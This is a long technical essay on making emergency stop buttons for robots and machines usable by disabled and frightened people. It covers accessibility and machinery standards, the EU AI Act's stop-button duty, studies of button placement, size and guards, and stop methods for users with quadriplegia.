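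Many machines now have a stop button on a screen, which makes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) relevant. The World Wide Web Consortium publishes the guidelines and released version 2.2 in 2023. They have no legal force of their own, but many laws and contracts adopt them, and EN 301 549 applies most of the earlier version, 2.1, to apps as well as web pages.

### Height

A button at the top of the ISO range, 1.7 metres, is about 0.48 metres above the ADA limit. Someone standing can press it easily, but many wheelchair users cannot reach it. A button between 0.6 and 1.22 metres, a little over half of the ISO range, satisfies both standards.

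The ADA lowers its maximum height for a button to 44 inches (1.12 metres) when a wheelchair user must reach forward over a counter more than 20 inches deep. This would affect a cooking robot with its stop button on the wall behind the worktop.

The ISO heights are also only a recommendation, so a manufacturer can go below 0.6 metres with good reason, such as serving people who have fallen and may not be able to reach higher. Children are a reason to avoid the top of the range. The ADA's advisory ranges put the highest comfortable reach at 36 inches (0.91 metres) for ages three and four, and 40 inches (1.02 metres) for ages five to eight. A button between 0.6 and 0.91 metres would suit both adults and young children, but toddlers would cause more false activations.

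Under an exception in the guide, if a space has two controls for the same thing, only one has to comply. A company could therefore keep a high button for standing staff and add a low one. But a wheelchair user could then use only the low button, which might be the farther one. Extra emergency stops are meant to shorten the reach, so it makes more sense to put all of them within the overlap.

Regulators have made exceptions to height limits before. When the U.S. Access Board lowered the ADA limit for a sideways reach from 54 inches to 48, cash machine manufacturers said that most new models could comply. Petrol pump manufacturers objected, citing safety requirements and the difficulty of fitting a redesigned pump on an existing kerb. The pumps received an exception that keeps the old limit, according to Corada's *36 CFR Parts 1190 and 1191 ADA and ABA Accessibility Guidelines*. A stop button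 manufacturer would find it hard to make the same case, because a button is much easier to move than the workings of a petrol pump.

### Force

The ADA Standards cap the force needed to operate a control at about 22 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 2.3-kilogram bag. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires controls to withstand foreseeable forces but gives no figure. It specifically mentions emergency stop devices, presumably because people hit them hard.

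A button that moves at 15 newtons and can take a blow from a fist meets both requirements, since one concerns the force needed to press it and the other the force it must withstand. A button that takes little force is easier to press by accident, however, and ISO 13850 also requires manufacturers to prevent that. The standard's preferred remedy is to put the button away from busy routes, which doesn't increase the force needed to press it.

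The U.S. Access Board says that operating a control with a closed fist is a reliable test of its usability, though the ADA Standards do not require it. A large, protruding emergency stop button will usually pass. Manufacturers could adopt the test at little cost, and it would rule out any control that depends on finger dexterity.

### Colour, labels and covers

Emergency stop buttons are marked in red on yellow, which doesn't help a blind person. According to the automation company Pilz, an ordinary stop button should preferably be black, grey or white and must never have the colours of an emergency stop. A blind user who finds two buttons of the same shape cannot tell which one is for emergencies.

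ISO's advice against text and symbols appears to make this worse by ruling out a label that people could feel. IDEC explains that a worker who cannot read the language on a label may hesitate. It also expects people to react faster to colours alone than to words, but offers no measurements. Both reasons concern people who can see the button, so neither justifies leaving out a tactile mark for people who cannot see it.

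Designers can meet both sets of rules by keeping the red and yellow and adding a second cue. They can give the emergency stop a different shape from every other control on the machine, and put a raised marker beside the yellow background rather than on it. Because the clause on text is a recommendation (a "should"), a manufacturer could also justify a tactile mark on the background itself. EN 301 549 also requires that a blind person be able to feel for the button without triggering it, which sighted designers may overlook. A button that moves at the lightest touch would fail this requirement.

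ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop on a cordless handset if the machine itself also has one that is always available. The manufacturer must prevent people from mistaking a disconnected handset for a live one, and may do so with a button that changes colour when it is active, a cover over an inactive button, or proper storage. A colour change alone meets the standard, but a blind user could not tell from it whether the button works. A cover that closes automatically would let them check by touch.

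The rules largely agree in discouraging covers on stop buttons. ISO 13850 advises manufacturers to avoid a protective collar around the button unless they need one to prevent accidental presses and nothing else is practicable. The European Commission's working group considered a full collar unacceptable in principle, though a manufacturer could show by testing that a particular one was suitable. The ADA guide notes that raised or flush buttons are easier to use than recessed ones.

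The working group also rejected the "flap stop", a yellow flap with a red button on it that covers a machine's start and stop buttons. Pressing the flap works the stop button underneath, but the flap stop is unavailable if someone leaves the flap open. The hazard analysis for the mammography robot proposed a button that the user must uncover before pressing it. An emergency stop must work with a single action, so this button would qualify only as an ordinary stop control.

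### Resetting a latched button

Resetting an emergency stop can conflict with the ADA Standards. Many emergency stops unlatch with a twist, but the standards exclude controls that require twisting the wrist. A person with arthritis may be able to stop a machine with the heel of the hand but not restart it.

In a workplace or a station this rarely matters, because staff do the resetting, and the ADA Standards exempt parts that only service or maintenance personnel use. The machine's instructions must also require an inspection before anyone releases the button. A home may have no staff, so someone who lives alone and depends on a robot for meals could stop it because of a false alarm, be unable to reset it, and miss a meal.

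Letting a second press release the button would avoid the twist, but a frightened person's repeated presses could then undo the stop. It would be better to release the button with a movement that needs no twist or tight grip, such as moving a large lever, and to require a separate command to start, since under ISO 13850 releasing the button must not restart the machine. The standard advises against keys because someone may leave the key in the button, where it could injure the hand of the next person to hit the button.

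### Acting on touch or on release

The pointer cancellation rule in WCAG protects people who touch the wrong thing. Someone with a tremor may land on "Pay now" while aiming for "Back". If the button acts only when the finger lifts, they can slide off it without activating it. On an emergency control, waiting for the finger to lift is dangerous. If a passenger holds a finger on the screen for half a second, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels another seven metres. A passenger who freezes with a finger on the glass would never trigger the stop.

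A screen button can meet the rule in any one of four ways:

| Option in WCAG | What it would mean for a stop button |
|---|---|
| Touching the button triggers nothing | The stop waits for a later event, such as lifting the finger |
| The action finishes when the finger lifts, and the user can abort or undo it | The stop still waits for the finger to lift |
| Lifting the finger reverses what the touch did | The machine stops on touch and starts again on release |
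| Acting on touch is essential | The machine stops on touch and stays stopped |

The reversal option stops the robot at once, but the robot would start moving again as soon as the user took their hand away. This breaks the machinery rule that a stop must hold until someone resets it. Only the last option stops the robot immediately and keeps it stopped.

WCAG treats a feature as "essential" only if removing it would fundamentally change the function and there is no other compliant way to achieve that function. A designer could argue that a stop button must act on press because a late stop is a different function from an immediate one, and some users will not lift the finger. An assessor could object that a button acting on release still stops the machine. The designer's argument seems right for a stop that prevents injury. It is much weaker for a button that cancels a delivery or ends a conversation,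 where a mistaken touch does more harm than a short delay, so those buttons should follow the ordinary rule.

With some exceptions, WCAG 2.2 also requires things that people tap to be at least 24 by 24 pixels, nominally about six millimetres across. IDEC's nameplates fit emergency stop buttons of 30 to 60 millimetres. A screen button that meets the WCAG minimum could therefore be about a fifth as wide as the smallest of those, or less.

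### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of that article of the AI Act, covers only "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must supply these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not give everyone a right to a stop button, although people sometimes cite it as though it did.

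The stop button is for the people assigned to human oversight. For a driverless shuttle, that would normally mean control room staff. Passengers, patients and pedestrians benefit from the oversight but have no right to the button.

The act requires the provider to equip the "deployer", meaning the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that this definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who has a robot for personal use at home is therefore not a deployer, and it is unclear who, if anyone, would have to oversee it.

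The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the act's list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A company that has put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling identical units without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. Robots without an Article 14 stop function could therefore remain on sale well after 2028.

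The same amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, notes in its summary *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if the product falls into a class that needs outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the machine itself. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet that threshold at present, according to a memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). An ordinary voice assistant that books tables or plays music would not normally be high-risk either, so Article 14 does not require it to have a stop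 control.

The Machinery Regulation may also end up without the AI Act's accessibility requirement. Article 16 of the act requires providers of high-risk systems to comply with EU accessibility law, but the amendment does not list it among the parts that the Commission must carry over into the regulation. The Commission could still add accessibility requirements. If it does not, the future rules for AI in machinery could provide for a stop function without requiring that disabled people be able to use it.

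### Whom each rule protects, and what anyone has to test

| Rule | Does it bind? | Whom it mainly protects | What an assessor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, in the EU from 20 January 2027 | Operators and others near the machine | Risk assessment and design |
| ISO 13850 | No, but useful evidence of compliance | Operators and others who may need to press | Colour, position, latching, reliability |
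| IEC 60947-5-5 | No, but useful evidence of compliance | The same people | The switch |
| ISO 10218 | No | Workers near industrial robots | The robot and its installation |
| ISO 13482 | No | People who use or meet personal care robots | The robot |
| ADA Standards | Yes, in the US facilities they cover | Disabled people using those facilities | Height, grip, force |
| EN 301 549 | Only through a law or contract | Disabled users of digital products | Hardware and software features |
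| European Accessibility Act | Yes, through national laws | Disabled consumers of listed products and services | Features and documents |
| WCAG 2.2 | Only through a law or contract | Disabled users of websites and apps | How the content behaves |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | People whom high-risk AI could harm | Oversight features |

None of these rules requires a manufacturer to test the stop control with disabled or frightened people. An inspector can check almost everything in the last column with a tape measure, a force gauge, a circuit diagram or a screen. The closed-fist test is the closest to a human trial, but it is optional, and an inspector who is calm and has full use of both hands can perform it. The main exception is medical devices, whose regulators expect tests with representative users.

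A manufacturer can therefore certify that its stop circuit fails dangerously fewer than three times per million hours without knowing how often a frightened resident with arthritis manages to press the button.

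## Designing a button that can be found and pressed

Engineers have timed people pressing stop buttons since the 1980s, but most of those tested were men who had just practised and knew where the button was. Research on how blind and disabled people find and press controls has mainly looked at coffee machines, phones and public toilets. Designers have to combine the two bodies of research, and only some of the resulting advice is backed by good measurements. The rest is reasonable guesswork.

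### Place

Fujitani, Oonishi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Proposal of a next-generation emergency stop system* that to press a stop button on a mobile robot, a person has to approach the robot while it is moving. A second button, fixed to a wall, helps anyone who has to remember its position or feel for it. According to IDEC, ISO's emergency stop standard suggests placing buttons at entrances, exits and the places where people load or unload the machine.

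The most detailed measurements of where to put a stop button come from a study of teach pendants, the hand-held control boxes technicians use to program industrial robots. Manufacturers used to put the stop button almost anywhere on the pendant. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, built a dummy pendant that could take a button half an inch or one inch across (1.3 or 2.5 centimetres) in any of ten locations. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 held down a touch pad while they watched a robot repeat a task. When the arm moved erratically, they let go of the pad and hit the stop button. Each man practised twenty stops and then made sixty timed ones, three for every combination of size and location.

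Averaging the results for each surface of the pendant gives these reach times:

| Surface | Half-inch button | One-inch button |
|---|---|---|
| Front, with the other keys | 0.128 seconds | 0.115 seconds |
| Right side | 0.146 seconds | 0.140 seconds |
| Left side | 0.167 seconds | 0.153 seconds |
| Top | 0.166 seconds | 0.160 seconds |

The button was quickest to reach on the front, probably because the hand could move there in one direction instead of changing course. But moving the larger button from the top to the front saved only about 0.045 seconds. A robot arm travelling at a quarter of a metre per second covers just over a centimetre in that time. Timing started when the hand left the pad, so the results leave out the time people spend noticing a fault and deciding to act. The surprised airline pilots, for comparison, lost about two seconds before they did anything.

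Collins mentions no disabled participants. All twelve men held the pendant in the left hand and pressed with the right, which a person with one working hand cannot do. For that person, the best place for the button may be where the thumb of the holding hand already rests.

A button close to the hand is also easy to hit by mistake. Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2016) treat quick operation and sure operation as conflicting demands that the designer has to balance when positioning the button (*Study of the optimal placement of the emergency stop device*).

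### Size

A larger button is quicker to hit, by an amount that designers can estimate. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, use a version of Fitts' law, a well-established formula for aimed movements:

movement time = k × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the button's size, and k is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. If k is 100 milliseconds, a hand 30 centimetres from a 3-centimetre button needs about 0.34 seconds to reach it. Doubling the button's width cuts the time to 0.25 seconds. Halving the distance has the same effect, because for a given k the time depends only on the ratio of D to S.

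The formula assumes that the person knows where the button is, so it leaves out the time spent searching. It gives the time a successful press takes, but not the chance that a press will fail. For a frightened or disabled user, the chance of failure usually matters more.

A 1986 experiment counted failed presses on kinds of stop button common on machinery. A mushroom-shaped button three inches (7.6 centimetres) across performed better than an unguarded one of seven-eighths of an inch (2.2 centimetres). Redesigning the surface of the mushroom head also significantly reduced failed presses under adverse conditions.

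Screen buttons are usually much smaller. According to *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices*, a study of 100 million touches on mobile devices found that people missed about 30% of targets 9 millimetres across and 10% of targets 15 millimetres across. Most of those touches presumably had nothing at stake, so the rates may be different in an emergency. Even so, they suggest that the accessibility minimum for web pages, nominally about 6 millimetres, is far too small for a stop button.

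According to *The Effects of Smart Home Interface Touch Button Design Features on Performance*, official recommendations for touch buttons range from a minimum of 9.5 millimetres to a preferred size of 22 or 23, the width of a large man's finger joint. The paper also describes an earlier experiment that tested buttons up to 30 millimetres. The 15 participants without a disability performed best at about 20 millimetres, while the 38 with a motor disability kept improving as the buttons grew. A company that tested only its able-bodied staff would see the benefit level off at about 20 millimetres and might not try larger buttons.

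### Shape and force

Shape can distinguish a stop button from nearby controls when colour can't. Chip factories have long had two emergency controls on the same equipment, one that cuts the power and one that stops the motion. An industry guideline, SEMI S2-93, requires the emergency stop to differ from the power cut-off in colour, shape and label, according to Machine Design's *Designing E-Stop Switches*. The emergency stop has an extended button instead of a mushroom head. Manufacturers can therefore build shape differences into ordinary equipment, but this doesn't establish that a frightened worker would feel the difference in time.

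Different button shapes would also help a blind resident whose robot has a pause button beside its emergency stop. Two round buttons of different sizes may be hard to tell apart by touch unless the resident can feel both. A tall mushroom head beside a flat square key is safer, since the resident can recognize either one without feeling the other.

Besides keeping the force needed to press a button within the legal maximum, designers can control how its resistance changes as it travels. Matsumoto, Takeshita and colleagues plot this change in *Ergonomic Operational Requirements of Emergency Stop Switches*. In the older switches they describe, resistance builds as the button goes down and dips only slightly when it latches. In a newer design, the internal springs push the contacts towards "off", so the resistance drops sharply once the latch engages and the user feels a distinct click.

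The older switches also had a range of travel in which a press could open the contacts and send the stop signal without engaging the latch, so the stop did not hold when the button came back up. Someone with a weak or trembling hand seems especially likely to press only halfway. Matsumoto and colleagues, who work for the newer switch's manufacturer, IDEC, report that it has no such range. Their evidence is mechanical, and they did not test the switch on people with weak hands. A buyer can check the claim by pressing a sample slowly and seeing whether the circuit ever opens before the button latches.

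### Guards and confirmation steps

A guard is anything that makes a button harder to press by accident, such as a raised collar or a hinged cover. In the 1986 experiment, people took longer to press a guarded button than an unguarded one and made more failed attempts. The ISO standard did not allow collars on equipment such as machine tools until its 2015 revision, according to IDEC, and it still treats them as a last resort.

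Guards can sometimes prevent missed activations too. The European Commission's working group noted that a collar on construction machinery may stop debris from building up around the button and jamming it. Debris could also jam the button on a robot that works in a kitchen or garden. A flexible seal might keep out the dirt without forcing the user to reach into a hole, but the manufacturer would need to check that the seal did not make the button too stiff.

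On a screen, the equivalent of a guard is a confirmation step, such as a second tap, a slider or a button that the user must hold down. All of these stop the machine later than a single tap would, and some people will never complete them. In *Enhancing Home Health Mobile Phone App Usability Through General Smartphone Training*, older people who were new to touchscreens often held a button for too long, which cancelled the press or set off a different function. They also tended to aim too low and to touch the screen unknowingly with a finger left hovering near it.

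An on-screen stop button should respond the same way to a brief tap and a long press. Counting near misses as presses will cause more false activations from hovering fingers, but this is acceptable on a machine that can stop and restart harmlessly.

### Labels

Even with the sparse labelling that ISO recommends, a stop button can still confuse people. On buttons that unlatch with a twist, manufacturers print arrows to show which way to turn. IDEC warns that a worker may take the arrows as instructions for stopping the machine. If the designer includes arrows, the ISO standard calls for nearly the same colour as the button so that they don't stand out.

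Showing which machine a button stops is harder. By default, an emergency stop covers the whole machine. Designers may divide a large installation into sections with separate stops, but each button must then show which section it controls. A trained operator can learn which button stops what, but a visitor to a care home who sees one of two robots pinning a resident's foot will press the nearest red button, whichever robot it belongs to. It is better for every button in the room to stop both robots than to ask the visitor to read a label, unless halting both would create a new danger.

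### Feedback

People in a hurry can fail to notice that they pressed the wrong thing. In *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions*, a study of controls for crewed aircraft working with drones, participants noticed all their errors when they had plenty of time but missed more than half of them under time pressure. Someone who taps beside a stop button may likewise believe that the machine is about to halt, and not try again in time.

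Late feedback can cause the opposite error, an unnecessary second press. *FingerType* compared ways to enter text. Repeated presses made up about 22% of errors with the method that had delayed visual feedback and about 17% with two methods that responded at once. The delay is a plausible cause, but the methods also differed in other ways.

A latching button with a strong click lets users feel immediately that it has gone down, even in the dark or in a noisy room. The click does not confirm that the machine has received the signal or stopped. A robot can confirm both by saying "stopping" as soon as the signal arrives and "stopped" when it has measured that its joints are still. A light or vibration should accompany the speech for people who cannot hear it.

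### Finding the button without sight

A flat touchscreen gives a blind user even less information than a red and yellow button, because its on-screen buttons have no edges to feel. Phones address this with a screen reader, which speaks the name of whatever is under the user's finger. The user slides a finger around until they hear the right name, then typically taps twice to activate it. Touching an item does not trigger it, so people can explore the screen without activating anything by accident. However, this makes an emergency stop slow, because the user must search the screen and then make a second gesture, possibly while an alarm drowns out the speech.

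Many public touchscreens have no screen reader, so a blind person feeling for one button can press others by accident. Guo, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *StateLens*, interviewed 16 blind people about such machines. One woman accidentally changed the settings on her fridge's touch panel every few weeks and had to call someone to check it. People who tried to search with a finger held just above the glass found this awkward and often touched the screen anyway.

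Braille labels help less than sighted designers may expect, because a person has to find a label before reading it, which is difficult on an unfamiliar machine with no clue about where to start. *Facade* (2017) notes that adding labels later usually takes a sighted helper to identify each function and stick the label in the right place. It proposes a 3D-printed sheet of raised buttons that fits over a flat panel and is based on a photograph the blind user takes.

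Guo and colleagues designed two accessories to let visually impaired people explore touchscreens that can't be modified without activating them by accident. One is a finger cap that covers most of the fingertip, with an opening that lets the finger touch the glass only when tilted. The other is a stylus that works only when the user touches a conductive strip on its side. Of the 14 visually impaired participants, aged 34 to 85, 13 completed the tests with these accessories.

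| | Finger cap | Stylus |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental touches per 100 trials | 7 | 3 |
| Average attempts needed to press on purpose | 1.9 | 2.5 |

People made fewer accidental touches with the stylus but needed more attempts, probably because the screen responded less readily to its conductive material than to a finger. Either way, they needed about two attempts to press a point that a researcher had already guided them to. With spoken guidance from an app, ordering a drink through several screens took them 98 to 122 seconds on average. The app gives people more independence when ordering coffee, but this is much too slow for stopping a machine that has caught someone's hand.

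The University of Michigan's *New phone case provides workaround for inaccessible touchscreens* (2023) describes a later device, BrushLens, a phone case with small clickers on its underside that press the right spot as the user brushes it across a screen. Six people with visual impairments and four with tremors or spasms tested it. A personal device like this can make an existing ticket machine accessible, but a manufacturer cannot assume that a frightened passenger will be holding one.

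In the *StateLens* tests, eight of the thirteen people sometimes tapped twice in quick succession, probably from habit, since seven of the eight knew Apple's screen reader well. A stop button that restarts the machine on the second press would therefore endanger them even when they were calm. The app was also sometimes slow to recognise that a press had worked, and some users pressed the same spot again, which selected the wrong item on the next screen. Guo and colleagues suggest an immediate sound to confirm each press, though they did not test one.

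For a machine that is still being designed, a physical button avoids much of this trouble. It needs a definite push, so a hand can rest on it lightly without setting it off, whereas an ordinary touchscreen responds to a touch alone. A raised ring around the button, lower than the button itself, would let people recognise the location by feel before their fingers reach the part that moves. The ring must be wide and shallow so that it doesn't block the heel of a hand.

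The button should be in the same place on every unit, where people can reach it by following something such as a door frame, a handrail or the edge of a screen. Researchers who design touch interfaces for blind people favour edges and corners for this reason. Twelve blind and low-vision people who tried a raised overlay with spoken feedback found that its fixed touch points helped them explore faster and anticipate what would happen. None of these studies timed a blind person finding an emergency stop on an unfamiliar machine. The evidence for a fixed position, a distinct shape and a raised ring comes from everyday tasks, where people could take their time.

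### Pull cords tied out of reach

The red emergency cord in an accessible toilet is a good example of a control for people in trouble. It calls for help instead of stopping a machine, but the user's task is similar. The cord should hang to the floor, where a person who has fallen can reach it, and pulling it takes no precise aim. *The Access Audit Handbook* gives inspectors a checklist for most of the remaining steps in getting help: whether the cord has two red bangles in the right positions, whether the alarm reaches a staffed area, and whether the alarm has both a light and a sound.

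People then tie the cord up, cut it short or tuck it behind a pipe. Euan's Guide, a British disabled access charity, surveyed more than 4,400 people, most of them disabled, for its *Access Survey Results 2025* (2026). Asked how often they saw a cord that was missing or out of reach from the floor, 14% answered most days, 11% once a week and 25% once a month. Only 31% had never seen one. In the charity's earlier *Accessible Toilet Survey* (2020), 61% of 769 people saw a dangerous cord at least once a month. The drop from 61% to 50% in the later survey may only mean that different people answered.

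These figures count sightings, so they do not show what share of cords are unusable, and people who have had bad experiences may be more likely to answer such a survey. But people do need the cords, and 8% of respondents in the recent survey had pulled one to call for help. One respondent was stuck for nearly 25 minutes in a restaurant toilet with a broken cord, and got out by texting a son, who rang the restaurant.

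People who tie up a cord probably want to keep it off a wet floor or prevent accidental pulls. Tying it up acts as a guard, but it also puts the cord out of reach of anyone lying on the floor. Staff could similarly block a robot's stop button after a few false alarms by putting a chair in front of it or taping a cup over it.

Euan's Guide distributes cards that hang from the emergency cord and remind people to leave it alone. It also advises venues to test the alarm and let the cord reach the floor. These measures are cheap, though the surveys do not show whether the cards work. A designer can do more by removing the reason for tampering. A low, wide push strip along the wall would not trail on a wet floor, and nobody could tie it up. A stop button that reports when it has gone months without a test could not detect the chair, but it would at least reveal a broken circuit.

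### When a guard is worth having

Helander and colleagues describe an operator's choice of whether to stop a movement using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. The operator can stop a dangerous movement, miss one, stop a safe movement by mistake, or let a safe one continue. How much evidence the operator should wait for depends on how common danger is and how serious each type of error is. If a supervisor punishes stoppages, operators may wait too long.

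A designer who is considering a guard faces the same trade-off and can work through it with numbers. Suppose that a guard cuts false activations from 1 in 1,000 uses of the machine to 1 in 10,000, and raises missed activations from 2% of emergencies to 10%. Suppose also that 1 use in 100,000 is an emergency. All of these figures are invented. Over ten million uses, they give:

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
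|---|---|---|
| False activations | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed activations in 100 emergencies, average user | 2 | 10 |
| Missed activations in 100 emergencies, users with weak hands | 2 | 60 |

For average users, the guard prevents 9,000 false stops and adds 8 missed ones, so it is worth having unless a missed stop is more than 1,125 times as harmful as a false one.

Whether that margin is generous depends on what a false stop does. If each false stop pauses a robot arm for thirty seconds, 1,125 of them cause a little over nine hours of waiting, spread across many people. A single crushed hand is worse than that, so the guard should be removed. On an escalator, if one false stop in a thousand causes a fall that breaks a bone, 1,125 false stops break about one bone, and the case for a guard is much stronger.

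The result also depends on how often emergencies happen, which the manufacturer of a new machine can hardly know. If 1 use in 10,000 is an emergency, the threshold falls from 1,125 to about 113.

Now take users with weak hands, whose missed activations rise from 2% to 60% because they cannot lift the cover and press beneath it. The guard adds 58 missed stops for them, and 9,000 divided by 58 is about 155. If a missed stop does 500 times as much harm as a false one, the guard passes the test for the average user but fails it badly for these users.

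As with the stop sequence, the overall average does not show how often these users miss. If one user in ten misses 60% of the time with the guard and everyone else misses about 4.4%, the overall rate is still 10%. A company that tested a representative crowd and reported only the total would correctly find that the guard reduces harm overall. But the guard would have reduced interruptions for everyone by taking a working stop control away from a tenth of users. Test results therefore need to be reported separately for each group that uses the control differently, with enough people in each group to make its result meaningful.

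The designer may not have to choose between the groups, because ISO's preferred remedy, moving the button away from busy routes, may make a guard unnecessary. Making the machine easy to restart also strengthens the case for an unguarded button for every user, because if a false stop causes half as much disruption, preventing it with a guard is half as useful.

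## Stopping a robot when the user cannot reach or press

Some of the people who could gain most from a robot at home cannot press a button of any size. A person whose arms and legs are paralysed may be able to steer a robot but not work its emergency stop. Home trials of such robots mainly measured how well users could move them, so designers have to infer from these trials how the same users might stop one.

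### Who held the stop in home trials

In 2016, Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and cannot speak after a stroke, used a PR2 at home for seven days. The PR2 is a wheeled, two-armed robot of roughly human size. Evans controlled it with a single mouse button and a head tracker, which moved a cursor as he turned his head. Grice and Kemp (2018) report in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* that he used the robot for about 22 and a half hours and attempted 59 tasks, including shaving and eating yogurt. They trained his wife, Jane, to use the robot's emergency stops. Two researchers also lived in the house, watched every session and engaged the safety stop between sessions.

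Evans benefited most from having the robot hold a hairbrush and a towel near his head, so that he could scratch and wipe his face in bed. One such session lasted about two and a half hours. He said the arrangement "completely obviated the need for a human caregiver" once the robot was on. This was true for scratching, but he still needed someone else to press the emergency stop. If everyone had gone out, he could have used only the cursor to stop the robot, and he could not have shouted to a neighbour for help.

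Ten years later, users still depended on someone else in much the same way. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* describes a twelve-day trial with one man, aged 39, who had no movement or feeling below a neck injury. Sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to move his wrists. The robot, a slim wheeled machine called Stretch, had its stop button on its head, and a researcher stayed nearby to press it. In one task the robot drove from his bedroom to the kitchen, so a caregiver at his bedside would have been as far from the button as he was.

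Neither trial left its user alone with the robot, so the absence of injuries is weak evidence that doing so would be safe. A caregiver who needs 20 seconds to arrive cannot prevent a collision, because an arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second could cover five metres in that time. The caregiver can still free someone who is trapped, but the user needs their own way to stop the robot in the first second or two.

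This problem is more pressing with feeding robots because they work at the user's face. *Development of a Feeding Assistive Robot* (2023) describes a small arm with a separate "stop" command and an emergency power button, which helps only users who can reach it. The arm takes about seven seconds to bring food close to the mouth and responds to a command after 1.03 seconds on average. If the spoon travels 35 centimetres at a steady speed, and a stop takes as long as any other command, the spoon moves another five centimetres before it halts. That distance is tolerable at the start of the approach but too far when the spoon is right in front of the teeth.

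*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes another feeding robot, which users controlled through a touchscreen. Several clicked repeatedly because the buttons gave no feedback. One woman with a motor impairment felt threatened when the thick arm first came towards her. Someone in her position should be able to halt the arm without having to find a button on the screen.

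### Letting go

With a release-to-stop control, the user doesn't have to find a separate stop button. The robot also stops if the user drops the device or faints.

*Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots* (Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak, 2023) compared this with two other methods. Ten people with motor impairments, aged 21 to 46, steered a Stretch robot around a kitchen over the internet, using their own trackpads, mouth-held styluses and other devices.

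| Method | What makes the robot move | What makes it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One click gives two seconds of movement | The two seconds run out |
| Press and release | The user holds the button down | The user lets go |
| Click-click | One click starts it | A second click |

Most of the ten participants preferred press and release. None preferred steps, because a minute of movement takes 30 clicks and the repeated clicking tired them. They chose based on comfort and control during ordinary tasks, and nobody had to stop a malfunctioning robot. Still, the most popular method also stops the robot when the user does nothing, which is convenient for designers.

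One participant could not use a control that must be held down, because he steered with a head array, a set of sensors around a headrest, which could not hold a cursor button down. He could use click-click, where one click starts the robot and a second stops it, but this is the riskiest of the three controls because the robot keeps moving if he misses the second click. A step limits the movement to two seconds, or half a metre at a quarter of a metre per second. Click-click would be safer for him if the first click started a movement of limited length and any further click stopped it early.

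The PR2's arm also moved in steps, with each click moving the gripper between 1.5 and 25 centimetres, depending on a setting the user chose. Using long steps in open space and short ones near the face would save some clicking, but the user would have to remember to change the setting.

### Three-position enabling switches

A release-to-stop control fails if the user clenches it in fright. Technicians who program factory robots have a switch that deals with this, usually on the back or side of the hand-held control box. It has three positions:

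1. With the switch released, the robot cannot move.
2. With the switch pressed lightly to the middle, the robot may move if the technician also commands it to.
3. With the switch squeezed hard, the robot stops.

Both letting go and clenching therefore stop the robot. After a hard squeeze, the technician must release the switch completely before the robot can move again. Otherwise, a hand relaxing from a clench would pass through the middle position and could restart the robot.

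The design assumes a hand that is strong, steady and quick to change its grip. Disabled users may have none of these, and the switch responds differently to each difficulty:

| What the hand does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Opens in a spasm | The robot stops |
| Clenches in a strong spasm | The robot stops |
| Clenches weakly | The switch may stay in the middle, and the robot keeps moving |
| Stiffens without changing its grip | The switch stays in the middle, and the robot keeps moving |
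| Trembles | The robot may stop again and again |
| Tires | The switch slips to released, and the robot stops |

The dangerous cases are when the user clenches weakly or their hand stiffens in place. A lighter spring would let a weak clench reach the third position, but a tremor would then reach it too. Manufacturers would have to match the spring to each user's strength, which may differ between morning and evening. A lighter spring also wouldn't help a user whose hand stiffens in place.

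A user who has ten spasms an hour gets ten needless stops, and a helper who is tired of them may tape the switch in its middle position. As with the toilet cords that people tie out of reach, the remedy is to make false triggers less annoying. The robot could resume from where it halted once the user grips the switch again and gives a new command.

### Controls for the head, mouth and eyes

People who cannot use their hands often already have a device for controlling a wheelchair or computer, and the same device can trigger a stop. Each type of device has its own weakness in an emergency.

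**Head arrays** respond when the user presses their head against a sensor or moves it towards one. A startled user may jerk in any direction, so making every sensor stop a moving robot is safer than reserving one sensor for stopping.

**Sip-and-puff controls** detect whether the user sucks or blows on a tube. They suit people who cannot move below the neck but are awkward with a feeding robot, because the user's mouth is full when the spoon is closest. A cough can also register as a puff and send an unintended command. If any change in pressure stops the robot, a cough becomes a useful way to stop it.

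**Single switches** sit beside a part of the body that the user can move reliably, such as the cheek, knee or foot. Often, the computer highlights commands one at a time, and the user presses the switch when the right one lights up. With eight commands lit for a second each, the user waits about four seconds on average for "stop". Pressing the switch should therefore stop the robot whenever it is moving, whichever command is highlighted.

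**Gaze controls** track where the user looks and usually select a button after the user has looked at it for a set time. A frightened person is likely to look at the robot arm instead of the button. The designer could instead make the robot move only while the user looks at a "go" target and stop when they look away. This works better for driving to another room than for feeding, because a user who is being fed wants to watch the spoon.

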